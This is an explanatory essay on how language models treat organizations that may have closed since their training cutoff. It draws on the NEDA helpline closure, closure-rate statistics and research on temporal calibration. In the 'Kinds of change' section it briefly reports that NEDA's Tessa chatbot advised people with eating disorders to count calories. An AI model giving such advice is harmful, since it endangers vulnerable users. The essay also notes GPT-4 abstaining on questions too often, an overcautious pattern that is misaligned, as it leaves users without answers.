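# How language models should handle knowledge of organizations that may no longer exist

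## Why do language models speak of closed organizations as if they were open?

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. Most of what it can state about companies, charities, agencies and research institutes comes from that text, which ends at some date. People then use the model for months or years, during which some of those organizations close, merge, change their names or are taken over. The model may still describe them as they were when the text ended. Such an answer is outdated rather than invented, because it was once true.

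Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, corrects one such answer by hand. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which contains that model's instructions as of 9 November, tells Claude to direct people seeking support for eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA, the National Eating Disorders Association, because "NEDA has been permanently disconnected". In Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), this line is absent from the instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 of 18 January 2026 but present in those for Opus 4.6 of 5 February. The company kept it for later models, including the one in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and corrected an error in the Alliance's name along the way.

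NEDA, a US charity, closed its helpline in 2023. Nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year, according to WHYY's 2023 report *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Contacts had more than doubled since the start of the pandemic, and many of the people writing in were suicidal or described abuse. NEDA's managers argued that volunteers without crisis training could not handle these contacts. They also cited legal duties to report self-harm and child abuse, rising insurance premiums, and a backlog that could delay replies by 6 to 11 days. The staff learned on 31 March that they would lose their jobs, four days after they had notified NEDA that their vote to unionize was certified. NEDA denied any connection. WHYY puts the closure in May, but NEDA's closing notice gave 1 June as the last day of the service, which had run since 1999 and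 had already stopped accepting new requests.

The charity itself is still open. As of October 2026, NEDA's website offered a screening test and a treatment finder. Its *Get Help* page, at the helpline's old web address, lists the telephone lines of three partner organizations, including the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. The helpline ended but the organization continued, and Anthropic's wording doesn't distinguish the two. Claude could take that wording literally and tell someone that NEDA no longer exists, when its treatment finder might be just what that person needs. "Disconnected" is not quite right for the telephone number either. The Alliance took it over and redirects calls to its own therapists, as it announced in *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023), so a person in distress can still call it to talk to somebody. UNC's *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*,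 a page for University of North Carolina students and staff, is more exact in about as many words: it describes the charity's other services as current, notes that the helpline has ended, and refers callers to the Alliance.

### Stored knowledge, retrieved pages and the system prompt

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts the next word of its training text well. The training cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. Developers seldom move this date after releasing a model. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *LLMLagBench*: further training of a large model is often impractical, and it can damage what the model has already learned, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A model's knowledge of a particular subject may also become sparse well before the stated cutoff.

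People may still be using a model long after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge extends to the end of January 2025. On 1 September 2026, nineteen months later, the company still listed it among its most recent models. If someone asked it about a small charity that day and it didn't search the web, its description would have been based on information at least nineteen months old.

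A model's parameters contain no dated list of organizations from which someone could delete those that have closed. Retrieval is an alternative to relying on this stored knowledge. Software fetches documents from the web or a private store and gives them to the model with the question. This helps only if the model or the software around it identifies that a question needs a search, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models can fail to do so when a question depends on the date without mentioning one. The retrieved page may also be an old copy.

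In one study, researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. That figure had become the European Union's biological limit in February 2024, and the researchers' tests put the model's likely cutoff at October 2023. The model answered from older, laxer American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt. Applying this result to closures is an inference, but a small one, because the answer to "Does this charity have a helpline?" also depends on a date that the question doesn't mention. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer, or evaded, 95 percent of the study's questions about events after December 2024, when its knowledge of the news fell away. A question about a helpline contains a familiar name and no recent event that the model might fail to recognize.

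A system prompt is text from the developer or operator that the model reads before the user's first message in every conversation. Anthropic uses one in the Claude apps to supply current information, such as the date, and to steer behaviour, and the NEDA line is part of it. Adding a correction there takes minutes and needs no retraining. However, Anthropic's updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products, so a counselling app built that way would not receive the NEDA line unless its makers wrote one themselves. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so it is hard to tell whether other developers make similar corrections.

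The training cutoff does not explain why Claude Opus 5 might describe the NEDA helpline as open. The helpline closed on 1 June 2023, and Anthropic places the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026, so news of the closure had three years to enter the training text. The cutoff does explain another notice in the same prompt, which says that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Both dates fall after the cutoff, and the company states that Claude knows of these events only from the notice. If Claude does get the helpline wrong, the error must have another cause, but the prompt does not show whether it does. Anthropic may have added the line about NEDA purely as a precaution, since a developer might want certainty about a helpline even if its model nearly always got the answer right.

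### Kinds of change

"No longer exists" can refer to several events that need different corrections. The NEDA case and the published prompts include examples of most of them.

- *Closure* is the end of an organization, post, service or project. NEDA's helpline is one case. Tessa, the chatbot that NEDA meant to offer in its place, is another: it too was soon gone, after it had advised people with eating disorders to count calories, as CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* recounts.
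- *Transfer to a successor* leaves some part of the old body working under new management. The Alliance's purchase of the helpline number is a small example. An old leaflet with that number on it names the wrong charity and still puts the caller through to help.
- *Merger* would have been the word if NEDA had dissolved itself into the Alliance. The work and perhaps the staff would continue, and a model that declared NEDA "closed" would mislead almost as much as one that described it as independent.
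- *A new name* changes nothing else. In November 2025 Anthropic's prompt listed a browsing tool called Claude for Chrome; by January 2026 the same tool was Claude in Chrome. Somebody who asks under the old name needs the new one, and no warning about a closure.
- *A new office-holder* leaves the post as it was. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a reminder that Donald Trump had taken office as US president on 20 January 2025, about four months before the end of that model's reliable knowledge. As with NEDA, the company was reinforcing something the model could already have learned.
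- *A finished project* ends because its work is done. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her team tested Tessa on college students and followed them up after three and six months. The trial is over, its results stand, and nobody would say that it had shut down.
- *Dormancy* is the hardest to recognize, because activity stops and nobody announces an end. Tessa passed through something like it. When NEDA took down the chatbot's page, an official told reporters that the program was being "updated" and that a new version would be available soon. Anyone writing about Tessa that week had no sound basis for either tense.

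A change can also be temporary, as when Anthropic suspended its two models for nineteen days. A model whose training text ended during such a period would have good evidence of a closure that did not last.

### Why endings leave so little text

Language models can learn about an organization's founding more easily than about its closure, first because of verb tense. The past-tense sentence "NEDA's helpline began in 1999" will always be true, but the present-tense "NEDA runs a helpline" became false after 24 years. Every later mention of an organization also confirms that somebody founded it, so the evidence for a founding grows with time. Evidence for a closure tends to appear in one burst, if at all, because people then turn to other subjects.

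Text that describes an organization as open can also far outnumber reports of its closure. Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict the text in its training data, so common phrases influence them more than rare ones. For 24 years, people who listed the helpline on school noticeboards or in news stories about eating disorders wrote about it in the present tense. Reports of its closure came mostly from a few months of 2023.

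Old descriptions of an organization also stay online after a closure. In June 2025 the Town of Sudbury, Massachusetts, was still advising residents on its *Eating Disorders* page to contact the NEDA helpline by phone, chat or text. As of June 2026 The Recovery Village, a commercial site, still said that NEDA "runs" a free and confidential hotline. Both pages are more recent than the closure, so a developer who favoured newer documents to solve the problem would favour these too. Nobody notifies a town hall when a charity in another state ends a service, and a web page can go a decade without an update.

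Even news reports of a closure can describe the organization as if it were still open. WHYY's article mixes tenses because its reporter was describing the helpline while it was closing. In one paragraph the helpline has already shut, but a photo caption describes it as "now being phased out." The CBS News headline describes an "eating disorder helpline" shutting down a chatbot, although the helpline had already closed by then. A human reader sorts this out from context, but a program that learns from word sequences gets one more sentence in which the helpline is still operating.

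The closure of NEDA's helpline was unusually well reported, partly because it involved a labour dispute and a misbehaving chatbot. A three-person institute that loses its grant may leave only a last newsletter and a website that nobody renews, and some organizations leave even less. Models are trained only on written text, so they can't learn about a closure that nobody wrote about. If Anthropic still thought models needed a reminder of a widely reported closure three years later, obscure closures should be harder for models to pick up. This argument is based on how training works, with a handful of pages about one charity as illustration, and it doesn't establish how often models make the mistake.

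### Two ways of being wrong

The NEDA line corrects what can be called a false-present error, an unhedged present-tense statement about something that has closed. A hedge marks a statement as uncertain, as in "it may have closed since", or limits it to a date, as in "as of early 2023, NEDA ran a helpline".

Hedging every sentence about every organization would prevent nearly all false-present errors, but it would also produce needless hedges, which warn that an organization may have closed when it is still open and there was little reason for doubt. Suppose a user asks about a hundred institutes, three of which have closed. Plain present-tense answers would produce three false-present errors. Adding a warning to every answer would prevent those errors, but it would also put warnings on 97 open institutes, most of which didn't need one. Readers who see the same warning a hundred times will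 probably stop reading it, even in the three cases where it matters.

Better judgement about where to hedge eases the conflict. If the model could identify ten institutes as doubtful, including the three closed ones, it would need to give ten warnings, and the seven unnecessary ones would still have been reasonable when given. This depends on calibration, which is the match between how sure a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 90 percent sure that each of a hundred organizations is still open, about ninety of them are.

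How much harm each error does depends on what the user wants. Someone writing a history of eating-disorder charities is hardly affected by a wrong tense. Someone in distress may try only one phone call before giving up. For that person a dead number is a serious failure, and so is a vague warning that a working number may be out of service, if it stops them dialling. For crisis helplines, Anthropic partly avoids relying on the model's memory. When a classifier on its website detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a conversation, a banner appears with contacts supplied by ThroughLine, an outside specialist in online crisis support. Few other subjects have a maintained list like this. For an ordinary research institute or trade body, a model without search has only its training text and an estimate of how much may have changed since.

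## How likely is it that an organization has closed since the model last read about it?

Such an estimate needs two numbers: the time since the last sign that the organization was active, and the rate at which organizations like it close. Statisticians call this the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still in existence ends, and write it as λ (lambda). If λ stays the same from year to year, the chance that an organization has closed after Δ years is:

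P(closed) = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

The formula describes a population that loses the same fraction of its remaining members in every short interval, so the fraction still open after t years is exp(−λt). Out of 1,000 institutes with a closure rate λ of 0.05 a year, about 49 would close in the first year and about 46 of the remaining 951 in the second.

Δ should run from the last evidence date, the date of the most recent text from which the model learned that the organization was active. The training cutoff is easier to find because developers publish it, unlike last evidence dates, but counting from it can make Δ too short. A model may have last read about a small charity years before the cutoff, and the charity could have closed in any of those years.

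Suppose a model last read about the Harbour Institute, an invented research body, two years ago, when it had a director and a flagship project. Assume that the institute closes at a rate of 0.05 a year and that, while it is open, its director leaves at a rate of 0.15 a year and the project ends at a rate of 0.30 a year. The chance that the institute is still open is exp(−0.05 × 2), or about 90 percent. If it is open, there is a 74 percent chance that the same director is in charge and a 55 percent chance that the project is still running.

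A model could easily put all three claims into one sentence about the institute, its director and its project. Multiplying the three chances gives about a 37 percent chance that the sentence is true, assuming the director's departure and the project's end are unrelated. If directors tend to take their projects with them, the two changes coincide more often and the sentence is more likely to be true, though the chance is still at most about 50 percent.

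The claim that the institute exists is the one in the sentence least likely to be wrong. A model that warned only about closure would hedge a claim that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but not one that has a 45 percent chance. How likely an error must be to justify a warning depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Closure rates in company records

The best records of closures are for businesses. The UK's Office for National Statistics counted 280,000 business deaths among 2.86 million active businesses in 2024, a rate of 9.8 percent, in *Business demography, UK* (2025). The rate had been between 10 and 12 percent for the previous five years. *Chart of the week* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, puts deaths in 2025 at 285,245 on a register of 2.76 million, or about 10 percent. Another 83,195 businesses left the register in the first three months of 2026,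 according to the Office for National Statistics' *Business demography, quarterly, UK* (2026). In 2024 the rate was 16.5 percent in transport and storage, but 7.5 percent in education and 6.2 percent in property.

In these figures, a business dies when it stops trading and comes off the tax registers. Fewer than a third of the businesses that died in 2024 had two or more employees, so most were one-person businesses, which few models will have read much about.

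The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed workplaces that opened in March 2013, in *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating in 2023* (2024). It found that 79.6 percent were still operating after one year and 50.6 percent after five. The survival data convert to hazard rates of 0.23 in the first year, 0.14 in the second and about 0.08 in the tenth.

Older businesses close at even lower rates. Sherwood News (2025), using the same agency's data, reports that about a third of US businesses founded since 1994 lasted ten years, a fifth lasted twenty and around 13 percent lasted thirty. Those shares imply an annual closure rate of roughly 0.05 in the second decade and 0.04 in the third, so the rate assumed for the Harbour Institute would suit a business well over ten years old.

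For larger companies, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009. The hazard rate, λ, was roughly constant whatever a firm's age, and half of a typical group was gone in about ten years. Estimates of λ run from 0.058 to 0.099 per year, depending on the treatment of surviving firms. The higher estimate uses only firms that both appeared and disappeared during the study period, which leaves out the longest-lived. The lower one divides the number of deaths by the total years lived by all the firms, including thousands still trading in 2009.

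A firm "died" in this study when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 percent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. Another 28 percent have no specific cause. If these shares also apply to the hazard rate, between 0.5 and 3.6 percent of listed firms close in the strict sense each year. A listed firm that has vanished since a model last read about it has probably merged or been bought rather than shut down, so a warning that it "may have closed" would mention the less likely event.

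Legal records show even lower closure rates. In *Spreadsheets and Long Term Corporate Survival*, Croll (2012) looked up 78 British companies in the national register about sixteen years after they had bought software or training from his firm. Of those that had attended a seminar on risk analysis, 72.5 percent were still active, compared with 84.2 percent of the other customers. The samples are small and come from one seller's customer list, but they show that the rate depends heavily on how closure is defined, because Croll followed companies through changes of name, and a company can stay on the register after changing owners.

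| Group | What counts as an end | Approximate λ per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US workplaces, first year | No longer operating | 0.23 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| The same workplaces, tenth year | No longer operating | 0.08 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US businesses aged 20 to 30 | No longer operating | 0.04 | Sherwood News |
| All UK businesses, 2024 | Stopped trading, off the tax registers | 0.10 | Office for National Statistics |
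| Listed North American firms | Stopped reporting sales, including by merger | 0.06 to 0.10 | Daepp and colleagues |
| British companies, over 16 years | No longer active in the company register | 0.01 to 0.02 | Croll |

None of these rates was measured on charities, research institutes or government agencies, so applying one to the Harbour Institute means guessing which businesses it resembles. That guess should take size into account. Daepp and colleagues found that firms that started larger lasted longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) shows that average staff at the surviving workplaces grew from 9.1 in 1995 to 22.7 in 2017. Large organizations also generate more text, so the ones a model has read about are probably less likely to close than the average new business.

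### Where a constant rate fails

In the US figures, young businesses close at a higher rate than old ones, whereas a constant rate would make an institute founded last year and one founded in 1950 equally likely to close in the next twelve months. If the Harbour Institute had opened just before the last evidence date and behaved like a new American business, its chance of having closed after two years would be 31 percent instead of 9.5 percent. Over long periods, a constant rate based on young businesses overestimates closures. The average rate over the first ten years, about 0.106 a year, would leave only 4 percent of businesses open after thirty years, but around 13 percent survive.

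This pattern may partly reflect fragile organizations closing first, which lowers the average closure rate among the rest even if no single organization becomes safer. Suppose half of all institutes have a closure rate of 0.01 per year and half have a rate of 0.09. After two years, 9.2 percent of them have closed, close to the 9.5 percent that the formula gives for the average rate of 0.05. After ten years, 34 percent have closed, compared with the formula's 39 percent. For a gap of a year or two, a roughly correct λ therefore matters more than the exact shape of the curve.

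Young firms are not always more likely to die than older ones. Daepp and colleagues counted fewer deaths than expected in the first few years after firms entered the stock market, and they suggest that the money firms raise on entry protects them. A constant risk of death also fits listed companies in Britain quite well. In *Death on the Stock Exchange*, a study of 1,513 UK companies described by Cambridge Judge Business School, about half survived any given ten years for most of the period from 1948 to 2018. At that rate, about 12 of the companies should have lasted all seventy years, and 19 did.

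Grant-funded projects and fixed-term directorships break the assumption in another way, because they tend to end around recorded dates. Suppose the Harbour Institute's project had a three-year grant that began a year before the last evidence date. The project probably hasn't stopped early, but the money runs out about now, and whether it continues depends on whether the funder renewed the grant. The formula gives 55 percent regardless of when the grant ends, so a model that has read the end date would do better to use it.

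Closures also come in waves. Of the US mining, quarrying, and oil and gas workplaces that opened in 2013, 65.9 percent were operating in March 2015 and 50.6 percent a year later. Nearly a quarter of the survivors closed in that year, about twice the share that closed in the next. A model whose training text ended in early 2015 could have estimated λ carefully and still been far too confident that workplaces in that industry remained open. Research institutes would presumably also close in a wave if a large funder left their field.

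### What silence is worth

The estimate of 9.5 percent for the Harbour Institute treats both years since the last evidence date alike. But if the model's training cutoff falls halfway between that date and now, only a closure in the first year could appear in the training text. The absence of any report of a closure is therefore some evidence that the institute survived the first year. This evidence is stronger the more likely a closure was to be reported in the training text.

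Suppose the model has a 0.8 chance of learning about a first-year closure, as it might for an institute that newspapers cover. Of 10,000 such institutes, 488 close in the first year, and the model learns of roughly 390 of those closures. It has no report of closure for the other 9,610. Of these, 98 closed unnoticed in the first year and another 464 closed in the second, so the chance that one of them has closed is about 5.8 percent. For an obscure body, the chance of learning about a first-year closure might be only 0.1. The model then learns of 49 of the 488 closures, and the lack of a report lowers the chance that a body has closed only from about 9.5 percent to about 9.1 percent.

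In general, if s is the chance of reading about a closure and a is the part of Δ that lies before the cutoff:

P(closed, given no report) = 1 − exp(−λΔ) / (1 − s(1 − exp(−λa)))

When s is 1, the probability that the Harbour Institute has closed is 4.9 percent, the same as the simple formula gives if Δ starts at the cutoff. Counting from the cutoff therefore assumes that the model would have read about every closure before it. That may be fair for a national helpline whose closure was on the television news, but it is a poor assumption for a three-person institute.

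This calculation accounts for the absence of any report of a closure, but not for the absence of any evidence that the institute was active in the last year before the cutoff. A year without such evidence means little if the institute rarely appears in print, but it is suspicious if the institute normally issues an annual report and a monthly newsletter. Suppose a working institute has a 90 percent chance of leaving some dated trace in a year's training text, an institute that closed that year left none, and the chance of reading about the closure itself is 10 percent. The chance that the Harbour Institute has closed is then about 35 percent.

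A year with no text about an organization can count for or against its survival, depending on how much text the organization usually produces. To tell which, a model would need a rough idea of that normal amount. It would also have to allow for the fact that it has less training text from near its cutoff, which can make a busy organization look quiet.

### Learning how long facts last

Setting λ by hand for every kind of fact is impractical, so researchers have tried to learn it from data. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict how long a statement stays true, a task they called fact duration prediction. For instance, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" has a duration of four years. Their training data came from the start and end dates of facts in Wikidata, a public database,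 and from news sentences that mention a duration, such as a footballer's 12-month contract.

Their rule lowers the answering system's confidence in an answer when more time has passed since its training data was collected than the fact was predicted to last. In a simple version, the predictor gave a single duration, and confidence dropped to zero once that much time had passed. In another version, the predictor assigned probabilities to 13 durations ranging from seconds to centuries, and the system multiplied its confidence by the probability that the fact would last at least as long as the elapsed time. This multiplier serves the same purpose as exp(−λΔ), but its curve is learned from examples rather than assumed. If a model were 80 percent sure who directed the Harbour Institute two years ago, multiplying by 0.74 would lower its confidence to 59 percent today.

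Zhang and Choi tested the rule on 322 real search queries, using two systems trained on answers from 2018 and marking them against answers from 2021. The answers to 157 of the questions had changed in between, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.22 a year. This is between the assumed rates for the Harbour Institute's director and its project. It is high for facts in general, because the test set contains only questions whose answers depend on time. One system, T5, answered from its parameters alone, and its accuracy fell from 36.0 to 17.4 percent. The other, DPR, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and did no better.

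The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by confidence. They report reducing it by 50 to 60 percent. In their main results, the better predictor reduced it by 51 percent for T5 (from 0.265 to 0.131) and by 46 percent for DPR (from 0.433 to 0.235). Perfect knowledge of which answers had changed would have reduced it by 56 and 60 percent respectively, so the predictor came fairly close to the best possible result.

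Much of that gain did not depend on distinguishing one fact from another. As a control, Zhang and Choi lowered the confidence of every answer by the same amount, keeping the total reduction the same. This is much like hedging by putting the same warning on every answer. The error fell to 0.180 for T5 and 0.259 for DPR, so predictions about individual facts supplied a little over a third of the improvement for T5 and about an eighth for DPR.

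They also put the questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They counted abstentions on 86 percent of all the questions and 79 percent of those whose answers had not changed, and concluded that GPT-4 abstained too often. The count is harsh, partly because they treated any mention of the knowledge cutoff as an abstention, so a dated statement such as "as of September 2021, the director was …" would have counted as one. It is also harsh because GPT-4's knowledge ended in September 2021, after the changes in the test set. The result is best read as an early sign that chatbots hedged with little regard to which answers were likely to change.

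The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. They tested it on a small set of questions over a single three-year gap. A fact that usually lasts ten years can still change after one. The method also ignores the date when a fact became true. That date is irrelevant if the hazard rate is constant, but for a grant or a term of office it is often the most useful thing to know.

A language model can also learn some sense of how long facts tend to last. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a model on news from 2010 to 2018, with the year written in front of each text. They gave it 86 incomplete sentences about the future, such as where the Space Needle and the NBA All-Star Game would be in 2022. As the year in the sentence moved further ahead, the model spread its guesses more widely, fastest for things that often change location.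 An ordinary model stayed equally confident about everything. In a separate test, the model trained with years lost confidence faster in facts that had already changed in the previous decade. However, none of the models could supply the new answers, and 86 handwritten sentences are weak evidence.

The data that Dhingra and colleagues used for that separate test cover coaches, chairpersons, employers and owners, but not whether an organization still exists. Extending the result to closures is therefore an inference, and it calls for caution because past changes are less informative about closures. If a post has changed hands four times in ten years, its history shows how often it changes, but an institute closes only once, so its history before then contains no closure to learn from.

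A newer method has the same difficulty. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes software that learns a "shelf life" for each kind of entry in a medical record from how soon new values replace old ones. The shelf life is 4 days for blood pressure, 98 days for a course of treatment and 3,847 days for a gene mutation. When an institute closes, there may be no new value to record, so a model has to estimate the rate from similar institutes, whose closures also left little text.

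These scores need only the statement and the elapsed time, so they are a natural alternative to probes, which are classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes on six models.

### Lasting and changeable questions

A simpler approach is to predict only whether an answer can change, not how long it will stay true. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each one as lasting or changeable. They trained a small classifier that scored 0.91 on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and guessing gets 0.64. The best of the twelve language models they prompted, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81.

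The models' uncertainty was a much weaker guide. Its correlation with the labels never exceeded 0.35, which makes sense if a model can have high confidence in an answer that is out of date. Pletenev and colleagues also recorded when GPT-4o searched the web. Whether a question's answer could change predicted these searches about twice as well as any measure of uncertainty.

A model needs more than two categories, changeable and unchanging, to decide when to hedge. The answers to "Is the Harbour Institute open?" and "What is the price of gold?" can both change, but after a month only the answer about gold is almost certainly out of date. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer should change, from within an hour to never. The best of the six models tested, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52 percent of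 the time and came within one class 79 percent of the time. All six were open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. The class counted as right was another language model's majority answer, and human annotators agreed with it on 76 percent of a sample.

More than a quarter of the questions have answers that change at no fixed rate. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma each of these questions twice, with background that called for a different class each time. Gemma was right 47 percent of the time with one background and 45 percent with the other, but right with both on only 15 percent of the questions. That figure would have been about 21 percent if the two results were independent, so the model seems to have tended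 to give the same answer whatever the background. If that carries over to closures, a model might read that the Harbour Institute's main funder is pulling out and not change its estimate of the institute's prospects.

These labels describe how soon the answer changes, but not whether the subject of the question has itself changed or ended. Piryani and colleagues give "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" as an example of a slow and steady question, although the company has been called X since 2023. An ending can also make a changeable answer permanent. Zhang and Choi's predictor estimated that a television series' episode count would change within a year, although the series had already finished. Pletenev and colleagues point out that every question about a person has a lasting answer once that person dies, so their classifier would need information about who is still alive. It would likewise need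 information about whether the Harbour Institute has closed to predict how long a fact about it will hold. The classifier also made mistakes on questions about recent years because it had no access to the current date.

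## Does a model know what the date is, and does that change the tense it uses?

A model needs today's date to work out how old its evidence is, but it has no clock. The software around it can write the date into the system prompt or offer a tool that looks it up. Otherwise the model can only infer the date from its training text. Suppose its latest evidence about the Harbour Institute is from 2024, and it answers a question in 2026 as if it were still 2024. It would set Δ, the age of that evidence, to zero and therefore calculate a zero chance of closure, however good its estimate of λ.

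A model might also be able to say that it is 2026 and still write as if it were 2024. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured the two separately in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

### The year in the verbs and the year in the answer

The first measure uses an unfinished sentence, "In [year] there". A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers try every year in a range, and the tense-based year is the first for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more likely than "was" and "were". To find the stated year, they give the model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and average its answers.

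In 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, the tense-based year fell an average of about 10 months from the end of the training data. It was too early for eight models, too late for one and correct for four.

The tense-based year seems to come from simple patterns in the training text. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, trained its OLMo 2 models in two stages and publishes the text used in each, so the researchers could count how often different verbs follow "In [year] there". By these counts, the present was 2020 in the first-stage text and 2024 in the second-stage text. The two models they tested had tense-based years of 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and 2023 and 2024 after the second.

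Fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations, apparently teaches a model to state one consistent year, and the years in the examples largely determine which. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, gave years that varied widely between requests and averaged 2011, although its data ran to the end of 2023. After fine-tuning, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with every year in the examples shifted by a fixed number, the stated year shifted by almost exactly that number. With no years in the examples, the model settled on 2021.

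### Changing one without the other

Some developers tell their models the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the year, then tested it on 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the target in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in 1.7 percent. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, for example, the model answered "2041" if asked, but its verbs still switched tense at 2024.

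Fine-tuning on shifted years did little better. It moved the tense-based year to the target in one of eight models, which had a target of 2029. The models with targets of 2017 and 2041 came within three years, but the model with a target of 2223 stayed at 2022. The researchers also tried weight editing, which changes selected parameters directly. Edits aimed at the stated year changed it to the target in all eight cases but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked the year.

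Larger models did not reliably match their tense to the year they were given. The researchers gave target years to nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the right year every time, and the year implied by its tense matched the target in 53.3 percent of cases. Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time, but the year implied by its tense matched in only 1.1 percent.

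The 1.7 percent figure may understate how useful a date in the prompt is, because few people need a model to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. The figure amounts to about six matches in 351 target years. The small model's tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all of those matches fall among the 12 targets in that range. These years matter most for a model with data up to 2023, and the prompt worked for about half of them. Some of the matches may be luck, since the tense-based year also varied within that range for distant targets.

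Applying these results to organizations is an inference. The test sentence names a year, which the model can compare with its estimate of the current date, but "The Harbour Institute runs two programmes" contains no year and stays true unless something has happened to the institute. The date should affect how firmly the model states such a claim. In 2026, a model whose latest information about the institute is from 2024 would do better to write "as of 2024, it ran two programmes". The OLMo 2 results are a reason to doubt that a date in the system prompt will produce that wording on its own, but the study did not test descriptions.

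The researchers also tried 29 sentences that named an event but no year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Four versions of OLMo 2 favoured the past tense throughout, even for events after their training data ended. The clean switch from past to present therefore seems to depend on the sentence naming a year. Sentences about an institute usually don't, so their tense probably depends more on how people wrote about the institute than on any sense of the date.

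### A date in the question

Dates have a much stronger effect when they help a model choose between two facts it has already learned. A model may have read that one person chaired a company and, in later text, that somebody else took over. It may then give the older name a higher probability when a question has no date, but the newer name when the question includes one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this a parametric temporal conflict in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*.

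They searched for such conflicts in 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach, using four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Of the changes for which a model could produce the newer name at all, 4.1 to 10.3 percent were conflicts. Putting a short date before the question restored the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts. Instructing the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact restored it in only 15 to 42 percent.

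These success rates apply only to conflicts that Hossain and colleagues selected because a dated question brought out the newer name. They chose dates within the newer person's term, and they compared the probabilities of the two names instead of letting the models write. When they let the models write freely, no method produced the newer name consistently.

To be sure of a real handover, the researchers also discarded posts that had stood vacant between two holders, which are the cases most like a closure. When an institute closes, there may be no successor to name, and the only "newer fact" is that the older one is no longer true. A date in front of a question about the Harbour Institute could lead the model to say the institute had closed only if the closure appeared in its training data.

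On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, mostly by merging them, and abolished all 696 districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found that at least 20 knew of the reform, because they could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question gave an old address without mentioning the reform, 14 of the 20 named the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers. Adding a prefix that meant "as of" and named a month later than the reform raised this share to 100 percent for six of the 20.

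Phan and Nguyen then varied where the date appeared, using 80 old addresses that left out the province. They first put today's date in the system prompt and switched reasoning off, so most models answered without working through intermediate steps. Ten of 12 models still named only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. Moving the date into the question as an "as of" prefix lowered that share by 74 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 and by 8 points for another model, though the smaller estimate is uncertain. With reasoning switched on, the prefix removed such answers for seven of eight models. Putting today's date in the system prompt still left 70 to 78 percent of them for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

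When the models answered without reasoning, offering them a tool that returns the date hardly helped. Five of the six never called it, and the sixth called it for 29 percent of the questions but still gave the old province each time. But a date outside the question can work. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, automatically receives its knowledge cutoff and today's date before each conversation. With that text, it named only the new province in 55 percent of its answers to plain questions, compared with 9 percent without it.

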